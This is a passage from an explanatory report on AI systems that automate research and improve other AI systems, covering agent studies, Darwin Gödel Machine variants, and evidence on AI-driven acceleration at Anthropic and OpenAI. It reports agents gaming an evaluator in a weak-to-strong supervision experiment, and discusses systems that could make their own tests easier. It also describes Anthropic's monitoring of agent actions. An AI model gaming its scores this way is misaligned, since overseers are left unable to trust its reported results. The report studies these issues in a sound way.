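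The list comes from observation rather than measurement, so it doesn't show how common each failure is. Overexcitement may be fading, since the agents in the August study tended to drop attractive claims and hedge the rest until the papers were hard to read. Poor judgment about experiments appears in both studies.

People also did more in these four attempts than the word "autonomous" suggests. They chose the ideas after consulting the researchers whose papers had inspired them, stopped most of the failing experiments, and edited the successful paper with Claude to tone down its claims.

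### Nine agents and one number

Agents do much better when every experiment returns a trustworthy score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, describes an experiment on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The question matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the experiment, a small model plays the part of the people and teaches a larger one. The score, called the performance gap recovered, measures how much of the larger model's potential comes through:

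$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model after weak teaching} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model at its best} - \text{weak model}}.$$

If the weak model answers 60% of questions correctly and the strong one could reach 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means that the strong model gets 64.6% right. With a PGR of 0.97, it gets 79.4%. (The percentages are invented, but the two PGRs are the experiment's main results.)

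Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising published methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days. Each had its own workspace and access to a forum for sharing findings and a server that scored its ideas. Together they reached 0.97 after 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

People had made this possible by choosing the problem and how to score the results. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as changing the weight given to different training examples. Without different starting points, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score. Giving the agents a detailed workflow made the results worse because it kept them from trying small experiments before large ones.

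The best method carried over well to mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94, but less well to coding, with a PGR of 0.47. The second-best method reduced performance on coding. Anthropic also tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the training system for its commercial models, and found no statistically significant improvement. That test covered only one idea and used a simple form of scoring, so better methods may exist, but the agents had probably exploited quirks of the small models and datasets they were given. In the later experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, which targeted faults such as deception, the agents' methods did carry over to larger models.

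Some agents gamed the evaluator. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it had the strong model choose that answer and ignored the teacher. People found and disqualified these entries. Without this human review, the experiment could have ended with a high score and no progress on supervision.

Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments may make up for poor research judgment. The result supports this for problems where a score measures success well. On the questions that Kirgis and colleagues posed, the agents had money left for more experiments but didn't spend it.

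### A run with no human step

Ganesan, an independent researcher, built the Infinity Machine to run from a laptop and a cloud account (*Infinity Machine*, 2026). In its autonomous mode, separate agents, rather than a person, choose a problem and write a program that scores solutions. Other agents try to fool that program, search for a solution, check the result and write a report. A controlling program that the agents can't change passes the work from one agent to the next.

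For the first run, in October 2026, the agents had to pick an unsolved problem from mathematics, theoretical computer science or quantum information and beat the best known solution. A program had to be able to check the answer. The run took 1 hour and 42 minutes and cost $9.86.

The first agent chose a problem about codes that still work when digits are lost. A sender transmits one word from a list of 16-digit binary words, and two of its digits are lost. The receiver must be able to tell which word was sent, so no two words on the list can leave the same 14 digits. With four-digit words, 0000 and 1111 can both be on the list because they leave 00 and 11. The word 0011 can't be added because it can also leave 00. The aim is to make the list as long as possible.

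| Phase | Cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a problem | $3.14 | The agent cited a 2026 paper for a record of 215 words and wrote the scoring program, which then passed tests on known right and wrong answers |
| First audit | $1.32 | Another agent found longer lists, of up to 223 words, on a public leaderboard and rejected the task |
| Repair | $0.85 | The first agent changed the record to 223 and made that list the starting point |
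| Second audit | $0.58 | The task passed |
| Search | $3.46 | Six attempts, in three rounds of two, failed to find 224 words |
| Independent check | $0.19 | An agent that had not seen the scoring program wrote its own and confirmed the 223-word list |
| Report | $0.32 | The agent reported a tie and credited the people who held the record |

The first audit mattered most, because without it the search might have found 216 words and reported a record that others had already beaten. The auditor also wrote 18 invalid solutions to test the scoring program, which rejected them all.

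The search itself was less impressive. One agent wrote a program that tested about 190 million changes per second on each processor core. Another removed dozens of words at a time and looked for the best way to refill the gaps. But in the last round, both agents had instructions to be conservative and returned the list they had started with. The problem was also a poor choice, because many other agents had been working on it and had raised the record from 216 to 223 in the previous five weeks.

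Ganesan then made the search instructions more adventurous and ran the system twice more. This time he named a table of records to search, and the agent picked an entry from it. In the second run, which cost $7.59, the agents looked for a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts any 31 numbers in order. The record is 180 comparisons. One agent found a network with 179, but it failed on one of the roughly two billion patterns it had to handle, so the run only tied the record. The third run, which cost $9.97, tied a record from 1998 for another kind of code.

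The second run also had a serious fault. The agent that wrote the task entered the scoring range backwards, so larger networks scored higher. A network with 186 comparisons received 1.0, the record of 180 received 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have received 0.364. The audit and the independent check both missed this. They tested whether the scoring program accepted valid networks, but not whether it ranked better ones higher. If the search had found a working network with 179 comparisons, the system would have treated it as a step backwards and left it out of the report. (Ganesan had made the same mistake himself on another task, but noticed it before the search began.)

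### Complete runs and useful results

The same search method had produced several new results in the days before, when Ganesan was involved. It worked on fourteen problems, at a total cost of about $180, and set four records in quantum information. One was a shorter circuit for preparing a state used in quantum error correction, with 44 gates in 6 layers. The best earlier circuits needed at least 7 layers. In a later project, the method redesigned part of an AI chip to use 77.7% less energy per calculation, according to simulations of a manufacturing process that exists only as a research model.

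For these projects, Ganesan chose the problems, wrote the scoring programs, and told the agents between sessions what had failed. When the agents kept returning their starting point on mathematical problems, he rewrote their search strategies, and the next session produced one of the four records. His help clearly mattered, but three autonomous runs are too few to show how much. If each problem had a 4-in-14 chance of yielding a record, three problems would yield none about 36% of the time.

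Of these systems, only the Infinity Machine in its autonomous mode and Fujimura's agent went from choosing a question to producing a checked report without human involvement. The Infinity Machine's three runs ended in ties. AI reviewers rated Fujimura's five papers at about workshop level, below the standard of a main conference. The AI Scientist also completed every stage, but people picked its best work.

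Ganesan's four records and Anthropic's method for small models are more valuable, but in both cases a person chose the problem and decided how to measure success. So no system in this group has both chosen its own problem and produced a result that experts would want.

None of these research systems carried out the last stage of inventing either, which is putting the result to use. For software, that stage may be easier to automate than choosing the problem. In an earlier experiment by members of the group behind the August study, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 built an iPhone app and released it by itself.

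## AI systems that design or rewrite AI systems

Most of the systems in the previous section were no more capable at the end of a project than at the start. An inventing system could improve with use if it applied its skills to itself or to its successor. AI systems have designed parts of other AI systems since at least 2017, and some now rewrite their own software and score clearly higher on tests as a result. But people have usually chosen what to improve and how to measure it, and few studies have tested whether a system also became better at making improvements.

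### Google's "child" network

In 2017, the Google researchers Barret Zoph and Quoc Le presented neural architecture search, in which one neural network designs another. A neural network consists of layers of simple calculations, and its architecture is the arrangement of those layers. A "controller" network wrote a description of a new network, one choice at a time. Software then built this "child" network, trained it to recognize small photographs and measured its accuracy. The controller adjusted itself to favor choices that had produced accurate children. The cycle was repeated thousands of times.

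Each layer of a child used filters, which are small pattern detectors that slide across the image. The controller picked one of four heights, one of four widths and one of four numbers of filters, so a layer had 64 possible versions. A network of 15 layers could take $64^{15}$ forms, or about $10^{27}$, even before the controller chose how to connect the layers. Engineers had listed every option the controller chose from, and had also fixed the type of layer, the training method, the photographs and the score.

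In late 2017, news reports announced that Google's AI had built its own AI "child". This was a later network, NASNet, for which the controller designed two small modules and engineers decided how to stack copies of them. The word "child" came from the researchers, but it is misleading because NASNet could recognize photographs but did not inherit the controller's ability to design networks.

### Four things a system can change

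"Self-improvement" can refer to very different changes. The weights in the third row of this table are the numbers a model learns in training.

| What the system changes | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Its answer | Until the task ends | An agent rereads its code and fixes a bug |
| Its surrounding software | Until another version replaces it | An agent writes itself a better editing tool |
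| Its trained weights | In every later use of the model | A model trains on solutions that it wrote and checked |
| The process that produces its successor | In every model that the process produces | An agent finds a better way to train the next model |

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building more capable successors, which then do the same. AlphaEvolve made a small change of that kind when it shortened Gemini's training time by 1%.

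### How ASI-Arch designs a network

ASI-Arch, developed at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partner institutes, is not limited to a fixed list of options. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it to design new forms of attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. Standard attention compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. Linear attention instead keeps a compressed running memory, so doubling the length only doubles the computation. The search started from DeltaNet, a linear attention design created by people.

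1. **Read.** The team condensed about 100 papers into some 150 notes before the search. In each round, the system retrieves the three notes most relevant to the weaknesses of earlier designs.
2. **Propose.** A language model receives one of the ten best designs so far as a parent and four others as examples. It explains its idea and writes the code. Automatic checks reject near-duplicates and basic errors, such as letting a model see the words it is supposed to predict.
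3. **Train.** The system trains a small version of the design and tests it. A debugging agent repairs crashes, and a monitor stops runs that are very slow or suspiciously good.
4. **Analyze.** Another model compares the result with closely related designs to work out which change made the difference.
5. **Store.** The lesson goes into a database for later rounds.

The system ranks designs by a fitness score,

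$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{3}\left[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + J\right],$$

where the two $\Delta$ terms are the improvements over DeltaNet in prediction error and in test results. The function $\sigma$ flattens large improvements so that neither term can dominate. $J$ is a language model's opinion, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as novelty, efficiency and elegance, so a third of the score depends on a model's judgment.

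### 105 designs and a small lead

The search and the later tests took about 20,000 hours of GPU time. Only five designs reached the largest size:

| Stage | Weights in each network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1,350 of 1,773 experiments passed the filters |
| Verification | 340 million | 105 of about 150 designs beat DeltaNet |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | The team selected five designs |

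The best of the five averaged 52.01% over 14 tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, both human designs. Its lead over DeltaNet was 0.97 percentage points, almost three times Mamba2's. On the eight tests that had guided the search, the five designs beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points. On the six new tests, the average margin was 0.29 points, and one of the five did worse than DeltaNet.

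Differences this small can depend on a single test. Gated DeltaNet, which human researchers designed to improve on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points lower in the same comparison. Most of that gap came from one set of yes-or-no questions.

The new designs also train 18–32% more slowly than DeltaNet, read text 41–48% more slowly and need 42–99% more memory. In the time the fastest of them takes to train on 15 billion tokens, DeltaNet could train on about 18 billion, which might reduce the new designs' lead.

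*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, gives the same 1,773 rounds, 105 designs and table of scores, but it comes from an overlapping team and so is not an independent check. It also gives the training text for the final test as 100 billion tokens, while the ASI-Arch paper gives 15 billion, and both figures can't be right for the same scores. The ASI-Arch team did repeat a shorter search twice with a different language model, and the two runs progressed at similar rates. This is stronger evidence for the search method than for the original designs.

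A separate search provides some further support for the method. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes AI agents that evaluated 63 candidates and found a design that kept its advantage over three newer designs at about 1.3 billion weights. None of those three came from ASI-Arch.

ASI-Arch mostly built on existing ideas. A language model traced 51.7% of the ideas in ASI-Arch's designs to the notes on human papers and 38.2% to lessons from its own experiments, and classified the other 10.1% as original. Among the 105 successful designs, the share from its own experiments rose to 44.8% and the original share fell to 6.6%. This suggests that storing the lessons helped, although the figures depend on the model's classification.

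### Training data and learning rules

ASI-Evolve applies a similar cycle to two other ingredients of a language model. For training data, it wrote rules for cleaning web text, such as removing duplicates and leftover formatting code. Xu, Mi and colleagues then trained a model with 3 billion weights on the cleaned text. It averaged 44.13 on 18 tests, compared with 40.17 for a model trained on the original text. The best human-prepared dataset scored 42.42, which is 1.71 points below ASI-Evolve's.

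The system also rewrote a reinforcement learning method, which trains a model by strengthening behavior that earns a reward. After 300 rounds, ten variants beat the standard method on a small model. On a larger model, three of them gave statistically significant gains in every area tested. The most striking result was a rise from 20% to 31.67% on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, which has only 30 problems, so the gain is three or four more correct answers.

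These are the components needed to build a successor, but nobody used them to train one. The models that ran the searches, such as GPT-4.1 and o3 in ASI-Arch, were not changed, and the small networks they designed could not have taken over the search. In this respect ASI-Arch and ASI-Evolve resemble Google's controller.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A system that rewrites its own software can use each improvement in the next round. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a strict version of this idea, the Gödel machine. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes it as a machine that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility, a measure of how well it will achieve its goal. But useful proofs of this kind are practically impossible to find. For example, giving an agent a new testing tool might help or confuse it, depending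 on how its model was trained, and no known mathematical method can determine which.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with an experiment. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, which at first holds a single simple agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
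2. A language model reads the records of tasks that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child takes a coding test. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The system draws parents at random, with odds in proportion to

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n},$$

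where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks an agent solves and $n$ is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to become the next parent. This proved useful, because the line leading to the best agent passed through two versions that scored worse than their parents.

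Over 80 rounds, the agents gave themselves tools for viewing and replacing a few lines instead of a whole file. They also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. The team compared the full system with simpler ones on SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from open-source software, and on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
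|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive, always changes the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always changes the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Letting the improved agents make the changes added 11 points on SWE-bench. However, a full run on that benchmark took two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 when the starting agent made all the changes, so the gap might have been smaller with equal budgets. The Polyglot scores come from 50 tasks that the system also used to choose between agents. On the whole benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7% of the tasks, and the gain was about a third smaller than on those 50.

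The SWE-bench result roughly matched the best human-designed open-source agent at the time but was below the best commercial ones. The model that proposed improvements could also see the benchmark's official tests for the failed tasks, so it could have gamed the evaluation. The team read the changes and found no agent that had memorized answers.

### Rewriting the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change how it chose which earlier agents to modify or how it turned failures into proposed changes. It relied on coding being both its task and the skill it needed to rewrite itself, whereas getting better at poetry, for example, would not make an agent better at editing its own software.

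*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes into one program, and lets the agent edit all of it. The system's gains on Polyglot were similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but it did significantly better than that system at reviewing papers and designing rewards for training robots, tasks that do not involve repairing software. The agents added a lasting memory and a record of how well earlier versions had performed, which made them better at producing new versions.

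The team then gave agents that had developed on these two tasks a new one, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The agents produced better graders, and nearly all the benefit came from the part of the agent that proposes changes. This is good evidence that an improvement procedure can itself improve. The language model and the tests stayed fixed, as did the method of choosing parent agents in the main experiments. The team writes that its results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

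Other descendants of the Gödel machine change different parts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools for itself during a task. Chen and colleagues' survey of 1,250 papers includes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluator evolves along with the agents. A fixed test eventually becomes too easy, but a system that changes its own test can raise its score by making the test easier.

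### Changing the weights

None of these agents changed the model it runs on. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) changed the model itself by having it write additional training text from a fixed amount of human text, then training it on what it wrote. This improved the model's basic abilities without help from a stronger model.

A-Evolve-Training automated more of the process, and Chen and colleagues consider it the closest published example of a closed loop. Over four rounds and several weeks, it ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion weights without human involvement. It chose changes to the data and training recipe, started the runs, read the results and decided what to keep. The final model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard and placed eighth of roughly 4,000. The best human entry scored 0.87.

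Partway through, the system's internal score was reaching record highs while its results on the outside test stayed the same. The system detected this and began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign. People had set the objective and the range of permitted changes, but nobody had to point out that the score had become misleading.

### How often people leave the loop

The survey by Chen and colleagues contains few closed loops, in which no person reviews the changes, and they are rarer in some areas than in others:

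| What the system improves | Papers | How closed the loops are |
|---|---|---|
| Its behavior in use, including answers and software | 393 | Usually one isolated part changes, and a fixed benchmark checks it |
| Its weights, through training | 340 | Some models supply their own data and teaching signal, but people usually audit the results |
| Its evaluator | 318 | Few systems rewrite their own definition of "better" without review |
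| The research process | 139 | Closed loops are rarest here |

The remaining 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety. The survey's categories don't exactly match the four kinds of change, since the first row includes some systems that adjust their weights while in use. Chen and colleagues sorted most papers by keywords in titles and abstracts, so the table shows where research is concentrated but doesn't measure the rate of automation.

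Early systems that revised their own answers often relied only on self-criticism, which frequently failed to correct their reasoning. Almost all the newer systems in the survey use an external signal, such as the result of running code or information from a source.

### Where the gains carried over

Changes to an agent's software can help a different model, because software doesn't depend on one set of weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues moved their best agents to other models and benchmarks:

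| Where the agent evolved | Where the team tested it | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

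The agent evolved on SWE-bench was useful in every setting, but the one evolved on Polyglot gained only slightly more than one point with the Claude models. The Polyglot agent had evolved using o3-mini, so many of its changes may have compensated for that model's weaknesses.

ASI-Arch's results were similarly uneven. The system turned the patterns in its 105 designs into general rules and applied them to three other families of networks. One family gained 2.05 points, but the other two gained only 0.35 and 0.14.

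### Where they leveled off

Progress stopped soonest in systems that lacked outside information. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, models criticized and revised their own answers ten times, and the amount of change fell by 55% over the rounds. The models were rewording their answers rather than improving them. A single outside check in the third round restarted progress.

Training on self-generated material can also make a model worse. One coding model's success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero, even though its reward came from a real test.

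In a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine where the starting agent did all the rewriting, progress soon tapered off. The full system kept improving for longer, but the paper leaves open whether more than 80 rounds would have helped. Better tools can improve an agent only to a limited extent if its underlying model stays the same.

ASI-Arch's fitness score began to flatten after about 900 experiments. Xu, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the formula, in which further gains add less and less to the score, and the underlying results kept improving. They also note that successful designs accumulated at a nearly constant rate throughout the search. But that count includes every design that beat DeltaNet, so it could keep rising even if the best design stopped improving.

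### Did the system get better at improving?

A system can produce a better final agent without getting better at making improvements. It may have had more attempts, or reached a design that was easy to improve. The direct test is to give an early and a later version of the system the same starting agent and the same budget, and see which produces the better successor.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, looked for this test in studies of self-improving systems published up to October 2026. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, 23 made some related comparison, but only 4 used identical starting points and equal budgets. Of a wider group of 90 studies that called their systems recursive self-improvement, 60% tested the result on tasks that had not been used to choose it, and 22% ran the whole loop at least twice more and checked those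 results properly. An AI assistant did much of the classification and made mistakes. In a random sample that people classified and checked, the last two figures were 45% and 14%.

Repeated runs matter because luck can look like steady progress. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that if a system tries 99 changes that make no real difference, and keeps each one that sets a new high score, it will record about four "improvements" on average. They also cite a robotics study in which one change after another passed its tests, but the robot never completed the task. A single run on SWE-bench costs $22,000, so many research groups can't afford to repeat it.

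## How much of AI development is automated at leading companies

AI companies use their current models to build the next ones. At Anthropic in 2026, Claude wrote most of the code and led about a quarter of the research and development. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But people still chose the goals, and much of the evidence for the faster pace is secret.

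### Code, bug fixes and a speed test

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was only a few percent before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure is probably a little too low, because the tracking software misses some of Claude's lines and the code not credited to Claude includes code that ordinary programs generate.

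A typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (Anthropic also gives the baseline as 2021–2025, although output had already begun to climb in 2025.) The company says this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since more code isn't necessarily better. For example, an agent might add a thousand lines to work around a bug that an engineer would fix by deleting a thousand.

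Some of the extra code does work that, according to Anthropic, wouldn't have happened without Claude. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but the company didn't get four years ahead of schedule, because it wouldn't otherwise have made the fixes.

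Anthropic compares Claude models by giving each new release the same task, which is to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. A person could do better than that, so the test doesn't show that Claude is 13 times better than people. The size of the gain also depends on how inefficient the starting program was. Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup in real training, where engineers have already removed much of the waste.

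Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and the mix of tasks changed over time. In one case, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to a single debugging setting in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days.

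In March, Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which the company thinks is somewhat too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judges it very unlikely that AI helps as much as having every employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. METR (2026) had found an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them.

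All of these figures are Anthropic's own. Tom's Hardware noted that nobody had audited them and that they appeared days after the company filed to go public.

### How Anthropic's automation index works

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index that covers research and development as a whole rather than only code. IT之家 describes how the company built it:

1. Anthropic sampled its internal records from July, including Slack messages and other documents, and compiled a list of about 15,000 tasks involved in developing models.
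2. It grouped the tasks into a tree with 542 nodes, of which 378 were the most detailed categories.
3. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate copy of Claude graded the work on Epoch AI's scale, from AL0 to AL5.

By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work (AL4) in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the measured work had reached AL5, the fully autonomous level.

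The share of work at AL4 or above rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but a percentage based on a threshold can exaggerate a change. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so over 64% was at exactly AL3. If Claude needed slightly less direction on those tasks, a large share of them could move to AL4 at once.

A more serious weakness is that a copy of Claude judged how much Claude had done, and AI judges tend to favor their own models' work. A human team could regrade a random sample of the tasks to estimate the size of this bias. The records may also introduce error because they log an agent's work in detail but miss some of the researchers' work, such as deciding to drop a bad idea while walking to work.

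Anthropic published figures on supervision alongside the index. One monitoring system checks agents' actions before they happen, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. Another reviews finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and passes the 50 or so most urgent to people. Researchers also supervise their own agents, but at this scale people can read only a tiny fraction of what the agents do, and other software selects that fraction.

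### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic also invited METR to examine whether AI was speeding up its research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on this from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

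Most of the public evidence comes from the Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Benchmarks become useless once models answer nearly everything correctly, so a combined scale makes it possible to compare models released years apart. METR measured how quickly the score had risen since October 2025 and divided that by the earlier rate:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
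|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, with other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment for Anthropic | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one method, so the wider range in the second row better reflects how uncertain the estimate is. METR's judgment applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clearly stated goal.

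Unreleased models made a large difference to the estimated pace of development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Anthropic had already estimated a rate of about 1.7 when it released a version of its Haiku model, and newer internal models, which outsiders can't test, raised the estimate to 1.9.

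METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the company's later rise look too steep. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which is different from doing 80% of the research. If Anthropic's progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the added 0.9, and progress without AI's help would still be about 1.2 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

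The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suggests that one such factor is the introduction of reasoning models, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. OpenAI's scores on the same kind of index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced these models. Nobody credited AI agents with that speedup, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's scores did not speed up in this way until late 2025, so its acceleration could be the same one-time benefit arriving later.

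If Anthropic was catching up on a training method, its progress should settle at the new rate, whereas if AI assistance is the main cause, progress should keep accelerating as the assistants improve. About a year of data is too little to tell which is happening, particularly when the estimated rate could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR saw evidence that might help show how much of AI development is automated, but the public can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was still able to publish those conclusions and state where they depended on redacted evidence. It also reported that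 much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it in full might not settle the question.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to report fast progress, but its Responsible Scaling Policy gives it a reason to avoid reporting that progress has doubled. The policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation plausibly explains the increase. Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the assessment and didn't see the redacted material, thinks it already has.

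In its August risk report, Anthropic publicly stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

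### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the company's chief scientist released its record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it receives any further training. If a text has $N$ tokens and the model gives each correct token $x_i$ a probability $p$ based on the text before it, the loss is

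$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. OpenAI tested its models on some of its own code that it had kept out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later model that began producing major results in mathematics. By the formula above, the typical probability for the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

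Most of that improvement is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, but mostly through reinforcement learning and other training that pretraining loss doesn't measure. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and computing power at once. OpenAI's president, Greg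 Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, ordinary human work could explain most of the sudden drop in loss.

The measurement could also be misleading. OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would distort the comparison if the company didn't correct for it. Mowshowitz doubts that such problems explain the recent fall, because it is so large.

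Other measures of ability haven't shown the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis, published on 5 December, that this is because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. A model with a higher loss might then score about as well on a benchmark as one with a lower loss if it makes better use of extra reasoning.

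Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI by publishing his company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Such curves help outsiders see how fast models are improving, but not whether people or AI agents made the improvements, because the same training method would produce the same curve either way.

### OpenAI's research intern and Google's evidence

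OpenAI aimed to build an AI "research intern" by September 2026, and its chief executive Sam Altman expects a fully automated AI researcher by 2028. It is unclear whether the company met the first goal, and the answer depends largely on what an intern has to do. Some research managers would be satisfied with a system that runs experiments as instructed, while others would want one that can work for a month and produce a result they can trust.

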